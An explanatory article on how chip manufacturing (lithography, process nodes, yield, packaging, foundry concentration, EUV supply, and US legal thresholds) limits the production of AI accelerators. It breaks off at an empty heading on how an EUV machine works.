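# How chip manufacturing limits the number of advanced AI systems

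## How an AI chip is made, and why 28 nanometres is a dividing line

Advanced AI systems run on AI accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia and Google design their accelerators but have them made by a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies. That foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%.

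How many AI systems can run at once depends on how many accelerators this chain of companies produces. Several parts of the chain are scarce: the machines that print circuits, the masks that carry the patterns, specialised memory, packaging lines, and engineers who can make all of it work together. A shortage of one of these may limit the number of chips, or it may only limit how many different designs reach production or keep new firms out of the business. Telling these effects apart takes some knowledge of how chips are made.

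Chipmakers divide their technology into generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer node, with more transistors (the switches that do the computing) in the same area. After 28 nm, chipmakers changed both how they print circuits and the shape of the transistor, and US law also has a dividing line there. The accelerators behind current AI systems are several generations beyond 28 nm, though public discussion often treats everything below 28 nm as one advanced class.

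### From design file to finished part

Nvidia's Rubin GPU contains 336 billion transistors on two dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, the 300 mm silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips together.

Design work ends at tape-out, when the engineers convert the design into a file with the exact shape of every transistor and wire. The foundry uses this file to make photomasks, or masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. As the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering described in 2022, a mask maker starts with a coated glass blank six inches square, draws the pattern on it with an electron beam or a laser, etches and inspects the plate, repairs any flaws it can, and mounts a thin protective film on top. Inspection matters because a flaw in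 the mask can repeat across the wafer. The full set of masks for one design, called a mask set, often costs tens of millions of dollars at an advanced node, and a design error found after this point almost certainly means a new tape-out and months of delay, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* explains.

The foundry then builds the chip on a blank wafer, layer by layer. In a typical cycle, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through the mask, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as described in *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and an etching machine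 cuts into the film beneath them. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer, or polish it flat for the next layer. The transistors are made first, and the metal wiring goes on top. The whole process has thousands of tightly coupled steps, according to *Semiconductor Litigation* by the law firm Fish & Richardson.

A single exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Engineers call this the reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for mask). Rubin consists of two dies because Nvidia could not print one die of twice the size. Large dies also use up wafers quickly. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm² and holds roughly 65 complete dies of 800 mm², since some dies are cut off at the round edge. That is enough for about 32 Rubin GPUs if every die works. In practice some dies are defective, and the share that works is called the yield.

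After fabrication, chips are tested, cut apart and packaged. The package connects the die to the circuit board, and for most of the industry's history it was cheap and received little attention. Packaging has become a separate manufacturing stage for accelerators because they need a lot of memory very close to the die. They use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. Rubin carries up to 288 GB of HBM, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM stacks on a common base using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The base has much finer wiring than a circuit board can hold, so data can move between memory and processor fast enough for AI work.

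Epoch AI estimates that fabrication of the logic dies falls roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM must be on hand when packaging begins, so the buyer must also secure it at least 8 weeks ahead. For an accelerator that ships on 31 December, that means fabricating the dies in early September and packaging them in early November. Epoch treats these lags as uncertain ranges, and they measure time before shipping, not how long each stage takes. A wafer usually spends three months or more in a leading-edge factory. A new design takes longer still. Nvidia had taped out Rubin by the end of August 2025, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) put its move into mass production at the start of April, about seven months later. A sudden rise in demand therefore cannot increase accelerator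 output within the same quarter unless the wafers are already well into production.

### The resolution limit

How finely a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. For a dense pattern of parallel lines, it equals the half-pitch, where the pitch is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. k₁ accounts for everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

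That floor exists because a pattern of lines splits light into separate beams, and the lens has to catch at least two of them to form an image of the lines. The finer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The best arrangement tilts the incoming light so that one beam just enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. The smallest pitch is then λ / 2NA, so the smallest half-pitch is λ / 4NA, which corresponds to k₁ = 0.25. Engineers get close to this floor by shaping the illumination and by using optical proximity correction, which distorts the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image comes out right.

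Most lithography in chip factories is deep ultraviolet (DUV). The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. In air it could never exceed 1. At the theoretical floor these "immersion" machines reach

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

Contrast vanishes at exactly 0.25, so factories work a little above it. A k₁ of 0.28 gives 40 nm.

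Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nm. Glass and air both absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses and with masks that reflect light where DUV masks let it through. Mirrors collect less light than a lens in water, and the standard EUV aperture is only 0.33, but the wavelength is 14 times shorter. With a k₁ of 0.3:

0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm.

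Semiconductor Engineering reports a resolution of 13 nm for the EUV machines in use in 2022, which is consistent with the calculation. A newer kind of EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.55, for which the same calculation gives about 7 nm. Only ASML sells either kind.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print below 36 nm by multiple patterning, which means forming one layer in several rounds. For lines at a half-pitch of 32 nm, the foundry can put every second line on one mask and the lines in between on another. Each mask then has a half-pitch of 64 nm, which DUV can easily print, and the foundry exposes and etches the wafer twice. If the second pattern is misaligned with the first, some gaps end up too narrow and others too wide. Another method avoids this problem by printing coarse lines once, growing a thin film on both sides of each line and then removing the original, which leaves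 two fine lines in place of one. It needs only one exposure for the lines, but more deposition and etching, and usually another mask to trim the ends. Repeating the film and removal steps divides the original pitch by four.

With these techniques, 193 nm DUV lithography can reach the 7 nm node, but it is too complex at 5 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering. At 7 nm, a chipmaker can choose between DUV and EUV. EUV is attractive partly because it replaces several DUV exposures of a critical layer with one.

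### Node names and what they measure

The formula also shows that node names are not measurements, a point that Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* also makes. EUV machines cannot print lines narrower than 12 or 13 nm in a single exposure, yet foundries use them to make "3 nm" chips. The number once tracked a physical dimension of the transistor, but below about 20 nm it became a label for a generation. TSMC's next node after 2 nm will be called A14, with the number now in tenths of a nanometre, and is due to enter volume production in 2028, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

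Foundries also sell several versions of the same node under different numbers. TSMC's "4 nm" processes are improved versions of its 5 nm technology, and the company counts them in the 5 nm family, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are made on a 4 nm process, so they belong to the 5 nm family too.

### What changed below 28 nm

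In a typical 28 nm process, the finest wiring has a half-pitch of about 45 nm, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. At the 20 nm node, the half-pitch fell to about 32 nm, below the 36 nm floor for a single exposure. Better lenses or resists could not have overcome that limit, so chipmakers had to start splitting their densest layers across multiple exposures. This made 28 nm the last major node that DUV could print mostly with one exposure per layer.

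The flat, or planar, transistor reached its limits at about the same time. In this design, current flows through a channel in the surface of the silicon, and an electrode on top, called the gate, switches the current on and off. When the channel is very short, current leaks through even when the transistor is off, because the gate touches the channel on only one side. Fish & Richardson say this problem appears below 20 nm. From about 2011 the industry moved to the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. The next design, gate-all-around, uses stacked sheets as the channel, with the gate on all four sides. TSMC's 5 and 3 nm families use FinFETs, and its 2 nm node is its first to use gate-all-around.

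Both changes add work. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, puts the number of masks for a chip at about 25 at 180 nm, 50 at 32 nm and 75 at 16 nm. Each extra mask adds at least one exposure and its accompanying steps, so a wafer spends longer in the factory and uses more machine time.

Whether chips below 28 nm still became cheaper per transistor is a long-running dispute. The quantity at issue is simple enough:

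cost per working transistor = cost of a wafer / (transistors per wafer × yield)

If a new node doubles the number of transistors on a wafer and yield stays the same, each transistor is 20% cheaper when the wafer costs 60% more to process, but 10% more expensive when the wafer costs 2.2 times as much. The consultancy International Business Strategies argued in the 2010s that the steady fall in cost per transistor had ended at 28 nm, because the extra patterning and the new transistor raised wafer costs about as fast as density increased. Intel told its investors that its own cost per transistor was still falling, because it was packing transistors closely enough to more than offset the rising cost of its wafers.

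Outsiders have trouble settling this because foundries publish neither wafer costs nor yields by node. Prices are a poor substitute because they include the foundry's margin. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) puts TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 at 66.4%, which means that customers across the whole company paid about three times the cost of production. A designer could see the price of a transistor rise while TSMC's cost of making it fell. A node will also look worse in a comparison made in its first year than in one made in its fourth. TSMC attributed most of a 1.3-point drop in its gross margin from the previous quarter to the start of 2 nm production.

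Demand for 28 nm chips is consistent with the pessimists' view. In 2022 Semiconductor Engineering still ranked 28 nm planar products among the largest markets by node, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, had just reported 75% higher revenue from them than a year earlier. Many products do not need anything newer. Accelerator designers, however, can put more transistors on a die only by moving to a denser node, because the reticle limit fixes the size of their dies. A newer node also uses less electricity per operation. Both gains would give them reason to move even if each transistor cost slightly more.

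### The legal lines at 28 nm and 16/14 nm

US law draws two main lines between old and new logic chips, each for a different purpose. The 28 nm line comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. Companies that take the money may not expand advanced production in China and other countries of concern, but the Department of Commerce allows exceptions for existing plants there that make "legacy" chips. *Legacy semiconductor* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines legacy logic as the 28 nm generation or older, which for a planar transistor means a gate length of 28 nm or more. A chip is never legacy if it is critical to national security, has FinFET or gate-all-around transistors, or has advanced three-dimensional packaging.

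US export controls use a lower threshold than 28 nm. As of August 2026, *Definitions of Terms*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, classes a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or is made at a node of 16/14 nm or below. The Bureau defines the node by referring to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, evidently because it could not rely on a measurement.

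The type of transistor sometimes matters more than the node size in deciding whether a process counts as advanced. Intel's 22 nm process qualifies because it used FinFETs, even though 22 nm is above the 16 nm threshold. A planar chip at 20 nm is neither legacy nor advanced-node.

For AI chips, the node is mostly a stand-in for performance. The controls of October 2022 required a licence to send China chips above certain performance thresholds, whatever the node. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had trouble applying them. A customer could misstate a chip's performance. The contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM, missed smaller chips that still exceeded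 the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another firm package it into a more powerful part. Because a foundry always knows which node it is running, the 2025 rule presumes that logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, are controlled AI chips. The presumption can be rebutted if the designer has government approval or meets certain conditions, or if an approved packaging company attests to the transistor count of the finished part.

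Since 2024, the Bureau has had separate controls on gate-all-around technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in its *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024) that parts of these controls were unclear.

### Which nodes AI accelerators use

"Sub-28 nm" covers more than a decade of manufacturing, from planar chips that DUV machines print with double patterning to gate-all-around chips that need EUV.

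| Node | Transistor | Finest layers | CHIPS Act rule | Export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Planar | DUV, mostly single exposure | Legacy | Not advanced-node |
| 20 nm | Planar | DUV, double patterning | Not legacy | Not advanced-node |
| 16/14 nm | FinFET | DUV, double patterning | Not legacy | Advanced-node |
| 7 nm | FinFET | DUV, multiple patterning, or EUV | Not legacy | Advanced-node |
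| 5 and 3 nm (TSMC) | FinFET | EUV | Not legacy | Advanced-node |
| 2 nm (TSMC) | Gate-all-around | EUV | Not legacy | Advanced-node |

Current AI accelerators are made on processes from the 5 and 3 nm families. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on TSMC's 4 nm-class processes, Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU on 3 nm. Nvidia's Rubin also uses 3 nm. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press reports, expects Rubin's 2027 successor, Rubin Ultra, to stay on a version of that node.

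Accelerators share these nodes with phone processors and other high-end chips. In the second quarter of 2026, 5 nm accounted for 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3 nm for 30% (TSMC, 2026). In the third quarter, 3 nm accounted for 33%, 5 nm for 28%, 7 nm for 10% and 2 nm for 8%. Older nodes, including 16 nm and 28 nm, made up the remaining 21%. These are shares of revenue, and wafers from newer nodes sell for far more. According to Hardwareluxx, 3 and 2 nm wafers were still a fairly small part of the roughly 4.5 million that TSMC shipped that quarter. A count of the world's sub-28 nm wafers would therefore greatly overstate the capacity that can make a current accelerator.

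## Why so few firms make leading-edge chips

Three companies make 2 nm-class logic chips in volume: TSMC, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and the American chipmaker Intel. Around 25 companies made chips at 130 nm, the newest node in about 2001. Published counts for the older nodes differ by several firms, mainly because some include companies that licensed another firm's process. Intel numbers its nodes differently, so the table places each one at its nearest equivalent.

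| Node | First volume production | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | about 2001 | about 25 |
| 90 nm | about 2003 | just under 20 |
| 65 nm | about 2006 | about 15 |
| 45/40 nm | about 2008 | about 12 |
| 32/28 nm | about 2010 | about 9 |
| 22/20 nm | about 2012 | about 5 |
| 16/14 nm | about 2014 | 6: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 4: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
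| 5 and 3 nm | 2020 and 2022 | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

The number of firms goes up at 16/14 nm because several foundries skipped 20 nm. The rows below 7 nm leave out SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no EUV machines.

The last two companies to drop out were UMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries, both for financial reasons. GlobalFoundries halted its 7 nm programme in August 2018, although it had already installed EUV machines in its New York factory. It would have needed billions of dollars more to build enough capacity, and few of its customers were ready to pay for 7 nm chips. AMD, its biggest customer, took its 7 nm products to TSMC. UMC had started making 14 nm chips in 2017, about two years after TSMC's comparable process, and decided in 2018 not to develop anything more advanced. It invested instead in 28 nm, 22 nm and specialised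 processes.

A foundry that reaches a node late misses the early sales. It also has to compete with a leader that has already depreciated much of its equipment and can therefore cut prices below the newcomer's costs.

### How large TSMC's share is

Estimates of TSMC's market share run from about a third to about 90%, depending on what the analyst counts as the market.

Estimates of TSMC's market share are lowest when the market is defined most broadly. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* gives TSMC 38% of a $320 billion market in 2025. The research firm Counterpoint defines that market to include companies that only package and test chips, and companies such as Texas Instruments that make their own chips. TSMC's share is much higher if only firms that manufacture for others count. Counterpoint puts it at 73% in both the first and second quarters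 of 2026, with Samsung second at about 7%. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* gives TSMC 68% of a $181 billion "open foundry" market for 2025.

The two analysts agree on TSMC's revenue, since 38% of $320 billion is about $122 billion and 68% of $181 billion is about $123 billion. Their percentages differ because they divide that revenue by different totals.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced fabrication. This is the relevant share for AI accelerators, because broader market shares include a great deal of capacity that cannot make them. Yole Group reports that the world's foundries used only 73% of their capacity in 2025, because companies built new factories after the 2021–2022 shortage faster than demand for wafers grew. Meanwhile, TSMC could not meet demand for 3 nm chips, and idle lines at older nodes cannot relieve that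 shortage.

TSMC's prices reflect the lack of alternatives. Its average price per wafer rose by about 16% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, partly because it sold more wafers from expensive new nodes. Late in 2025 it reportedly told customers to expect prices for its 5 nm and newer processes to rise another 5 to 10% from January 2026.

### What a factory costs

International Business Strategies estimated that a 2 nm chip factory, or fab, with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). That is $8 billion more than a 3 nm fab of the same size, because the 2 nm fab needs more EUV machines. Yole Group says a new fab at the most advanced nodes can cost more than $30 billion.

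The owner spends most of this money before selling the first wafer, so the cost per wafer depends heavily on how full the fab is. If the owner writes off the $28 billion over five years, that is $5.6 billion a year, or about $9,300 per wafer at the full output of 600,000 wafers a year. At half capacity it is about $18,700. Staff, materials and electricity are extra. IBS expected customers to pay about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, so a full fab is very profitable and a half-empty one much less so. A new entrant will probably have a half-empty fab for some time, and it may have to charge less because it lacks TSMC's record.

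Customers have large fixed costs too. IBS put the cost of designing a sizable 2 nm chip from scratch at $725 million, though a company that can reuse earlier designs pays less. To move the chip to another foundry, the designer has to redo part of that work, including the physical layout, because each foundry has its own design rules. Using a second supplier therefore adds design costs, even if that supplier charges less per wafer.

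### Yield, and why experience matters

A fab can have every machine it needs and still produce few working chips. The simplest model of yield is

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in cm² and D is the average number of fatal defects per cm². A × D is then the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the share of dies that have none, provided the defects fall independently and at random.

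At 0.1 defects per cm², an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has an average of 0.8 defects, and the share of dies with none is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. Of the roughly 65 dies on a wafer, about 29 have no defects. That is enough for 14 Rubin GPUs, compared with 32 if every die worked.

Small dies suffer much less from the same defects:

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 100 mm² die | Yield, 800 mm² die | Good 800 mm² dies per wafer |
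|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |

Foundries usually start a new node with phone processors because a process that is already good enough for a phone chip may be useless for a large accelerator.

Real defects tend to cluster. When several land on the same die, more of the other dies have none, so the formula slightly underestimates the yield for large dies. A standard correction for moderate clustering raises the 45% to about 49%.

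Designers can gain much more by making the chip tolerate faults. A GPU consists largely of identical processing blocks, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks on an 814 mm² die, but the main version ships with 132 active, so up to 12 can be faulty. If these blocks cover 60% of an 800 mm² die and there are 0.1 defects per cm², a die almost never has more than 12 bad blocks, so only a defect in the other 40% ruins it. The share of usable dies is then exp(−0.32), or about 73%, which gives 47 usable dies per wafer, of which only 29 are perfect. Every customer loses some computing power, because even a perfect die ships with 12 blocks switched off.

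Engineers reduce the defect density by testing finished wafers and tracing each kind of failure back through thousands of process steps. The more wafers a foundry runs, the faster it finds the causes, and it keeps much of what it learns secret. For an 800 mm² die, halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 per cm² more than doubles the number of working chips the same fab produces. A new foundry needs customers to run enough wafers to learn from, but customers would rather wait until its yield is good.

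C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, says the business requires technology leadership, excellent manufacturing and customers' trust, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家看對手 建廠沒捷徑*. Trust matters because a customer shares its product plans with the foundry and may have nothing to sell if the chips come late. Customers can also help pay for a fab. During the 2021–2022 shortage, some of TSMC's customers paid in advance to reserve capacity. Such payments lower the foundry's risk, but they are harder to get for a company with no production record.

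### Whether TSMC invested too little

In April 2026 Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A new fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after the decision to build it, and the number of advanced wafers in 2026 depends mostly on what TSMC decided between 2021 and 2023.

After a large increase in 2021, TSMC's capital spending stayed roughly flat, and it fell in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT came out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all said that demand for their AI services exceeds what they can supply. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that TSMC's restraint caused the present shortage and is holding back the whole AI industry. On this view, TSMC avoided the risk of empty fabs by shifting risk to its customers, who lose revenue when they cannot get chips. Only a serious competitor would change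 that, since TSMC now loses little by making customers wait.

Stratechery also calls TSMC's behaviour rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are investments it has already made, and they do not fall when orders fall. Wei said in January 2026 that he was nervous about the AI boom, and that careless spending on the scale TSMC then planned would be "a big disaster". The foundry market contracted in 2023, and Yole Group describes idle capacity in an industry that had just built too much in response to a shortage.

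If a 2 nm wafer sells for $30,000, even a half-empty fab covers its depreciation of $18,700 per wafer, with something left for running costs. The risk of overbuilding therefore looks modest at current prices, but those prices are high because chips are scarce, and they would fall if TSMC and its rivals all built too much at once. Cloud companies could also have secured more capacity by committing in 2022 or 2023 to buy it. Critics who say TSMC under-invested are right that the result is a shortage lasting years, but their criticism is less convincing given what TSMC could have known at the time.

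TSMC has since changed course. It spent $41 billion in 2025 and began 2026 with a budget of $52–56 billion. By October it had raised the budget to $60–64 billion, according to 张's Chinese transcript of its earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). The midpoint is about 50% above 2025 spending. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

Wei told investors in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the real increase in 2028 and 2029. According to the October transcript, nearly 20 factories were under construction, including packaging plants, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. TSMC used to stop adding capacity at a node once it reached its target, but it is now building more for 3 nm, including an extra fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that should start production in the first half of 2028. Liu also reports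 this in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*.

Until then it is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and getting more wafers out of existing fabs. IT之家's *台积电产能吃紧，消息称三星欲凭 2nm 工艺抢夺谷歌亚马逊服务器芯片订单* cites an industry estimate of about 600,000 wafers of unmet 3 nm demand in 2026. The figure is second-hand, and customers tend to over-order in a shortage. If it is right, the gap equals a year's output from one fab of the size IBS priced.

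### Samsung and Intel

Samsung has the customers it lacked a year ago, but its yields are still uncertain. Through much of 2025 only 30 to 40% of its 3 nm dies worked, according to Tom's Hardware, and Samsung had to buy Qualcomm processors made by TSMC for its own Galaxy S25 phones. Its 2 nm yield was below 50% in early 2026, and IT之家 cites about 60% for later in the year.

A yield figure is hard to interpret without the die size. If the 60% is for a 100 mm² chip, the simple formula gives a yield of 0.6 to the eighth power, or under 2%, for an 800 mm² die. Defect clustering and spare blocks would raise that, perhaps by a lot, but Samsung would still need much better yields to make large accelerators cheaply.

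Samsung's main test will be its new fab in Taylor, Texas. The company broke ground there in 2022 and planned to start production in 2024. Trial production may now begin in the second half of December 2026, with volume production in 2027, according to 世界新聞網's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion supply agreement with Samsung, which is due to make Tesla's AI6 chip at Taylor from the second half of 2027. Liang (2026) writes in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Tesla's earlier AI5 chip also depends on the Taylor fab, as does a possible 2 nm order from the chip designer Broadcom.

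Broadcom and Samsung signed a memorandum in July that they expect to be worth more than $200 billion over five years. It covers memory as well as foundry work, but The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026) does not break down the total. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) lists Google, Nvidia and AMD among the companies that had placed orders with Samsung or were negotiating by June, but does not identify which had already ordered.

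Samsung's second fab in Taylor, Texas, will come too late to ease the present shortage. The News' *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* reports that machines will arrive from 2029, production will start in 2030, and AMD and Nvidia have booked all of the fab's output. The fab will make the logic dies at the bottom of HBM stacks.

Intel has a working 2 nm-class process, called 18A, but still makes chips mostly for itself. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while sales between Intel's own divisions came to $6.3 billion (Intel, 2026). If nearly all of those sales were foundry work, outside customers paid about $0.4 billion. The division lost $1.9 billion, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier, and Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) links the improvement to better yields and faster production. *Intel slashes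 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel also cut the cost of 18A by 40%.

On 18 November Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) reports that Intel did not name the customer or the size of the deal. Trade reports had already linked Microsoft's Maia 2 accelerator to the process in 2025, so the customer may be one that was already reported. Tan also gave a yield of roughly 70%. If that figure is also for a die of about 100 mm², the formula gives a yield of about 6% for an 800 mm² die.

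Intel's next process, 14A, should start ramping up to high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). Intel therefore looks unlikely to take much accelerator production from TSMC before then, although its 18A process could supply smaller dies for multi-chip designs sooner.

### Rapidus and Terafab

Two projects are trying to build leading-edge chipmaking from scratch. Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government backing, is further along. It demonstrated a working 2 nm transistor at its fab in Hokkaido in July 2025.

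A processor also needs memory cells, each made of six transistors, and may contain hundreds of millions of these cells. Because the cells repeat the same pattern so many times, they expose defects that tests of single transistors miss. Rapidus was supposed to show working cells by the summer of 2026 but had not by the autumn, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026).

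In December, Rapidus postponed its high-performance AI chips to the fiscal year ending in March 2029, or later. Simpler chips should still enter production between October 2027 and March 2028. According to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), a Rapidus executive blamed additional customer requirements, which delayed the design kit, the files engineers need to design chips for a manufacturing process.

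The Japanese state is carrying most of the financial risk of Rapidus. The company has about 3 trillion yen ($18.6 billion) in public support and 167.6 billion yen from 32 private companies, according to DonanımHaber's *Beklenen oldu, Japonya'nın 2 nm çip üretim planı ertelendi*. Private investors have supplied about 5% of the total, and the combined funding is less than the price IBS gives for a single large 2 nm fab. In July 2026 Rapidus had no committed customer for volume production, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

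Terafab is a project by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site in Grimes County, Texas. Construction of a $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Earlier planning documents put the initial cost at $55 billion and the cost with expansion at as much as $119 billion.

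Musk's team is licensing Intel's 14A process, so it does not have to invent one, but it still has to learn to run it. Musk expects a test chip from a research fab in Austin around the second quarter of 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that he called the dates very aggressive and spoke of "big error bars".

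By Wei's figures, a fab begun in October 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Samsung's experience in Taylor is less encouraging. The company has made chips for decades, but it needed more than four years just to approach trial production there. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Terafab to take five to ten years. Terafab could plausibly do some test production in 2028, but no other fab's record suggests it could produce large volumes that year.

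TSMC's involvement could shorten this. Wei confirmed in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use capacity at Terafab, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such factory. Musk has since said that his own companies will build and run the fab, while leaving open that TSMC might lease part of it. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that TSMC would not license its technology to the project.

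### What a stoppage in Taiwan would remove

Most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or a major earthquake could shut them all down at once. If TSMC produces 90% of the world's advanced chips and its Arizona site makes 5 to 10% of those, losing the Taiwanese fabs would remove 81 to 86% of the world's supply. The Arizona share is an assumption, since TSMC does not publish its capacity by site.

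The loss of new AI accelerators would be even greater. Stratechery notes that TSMC sends its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and in January 2026 the company was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Packaging comes roughly eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so deliveries would mostly stop within about two months. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working, so the number of AI systems in use would not collapse, but it would grow little.

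TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity other firms would have to replace. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its 5, 3 and 2 nm families accounted for 69% of wafer revenue. If all revenue came from wafers and every wafer in those families sold for $30,000, TSMC sold about 1.07 million of them that quarter, or 360,000 a month. The first assumption overstates the count because some revenue comes from packaging and other services, while the second understates it because 5 and 3 nm wafers cost less than $30,000. Matching that output would probably take about seven fabs that each make 50,000 wafers a month. At $20–28 billion each, they would cost $140–200 billion, two to three times TSMC's record budget for 2026.

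Some replacements are already under way:

- TSMC's first Arizona fab is in production, and its second, for 3 nm, should start in the third quarter of 2027.
- TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, from 2028.
- Samsung's first Taylor fab should reach volume production in 2027.

Even if each of these four fabs reached a generous 50,000 wafers a month, they would replace only a little over half of the lost output, and not before about 2029. Intel could add more, but a customer needs years to get a design working on another company's process. New fabs begun in early 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032 on Wei's timetable, which assumes that TSMC has its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available. A reasonable estimate is therefore a partial recovery within two to three years and a full one after five or more. A later recovery is more likely if the engineers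 could not leave Taiwan, or if every builder ordered EUV machines from ASML at the same time.

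## EUV machines and the ceiling they set on output

Leading-edge fabs all depend on EUV machines from ASML, which shipped 44 standard (low-NA) machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The newer high-NA machines have a larger numerical aperture (NA).

An EUV machine can expose only so many wafers a year, so the number of machines in the world's fabs limits how many advanced chips can be made. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put that limit at about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He counts chips by the electrical power of the data centres they fill, as AI companies often do. His result depends most on how many wafers a machine exposes in an hour, which is one of the hardest inputs to check.

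### How an EUV machine works

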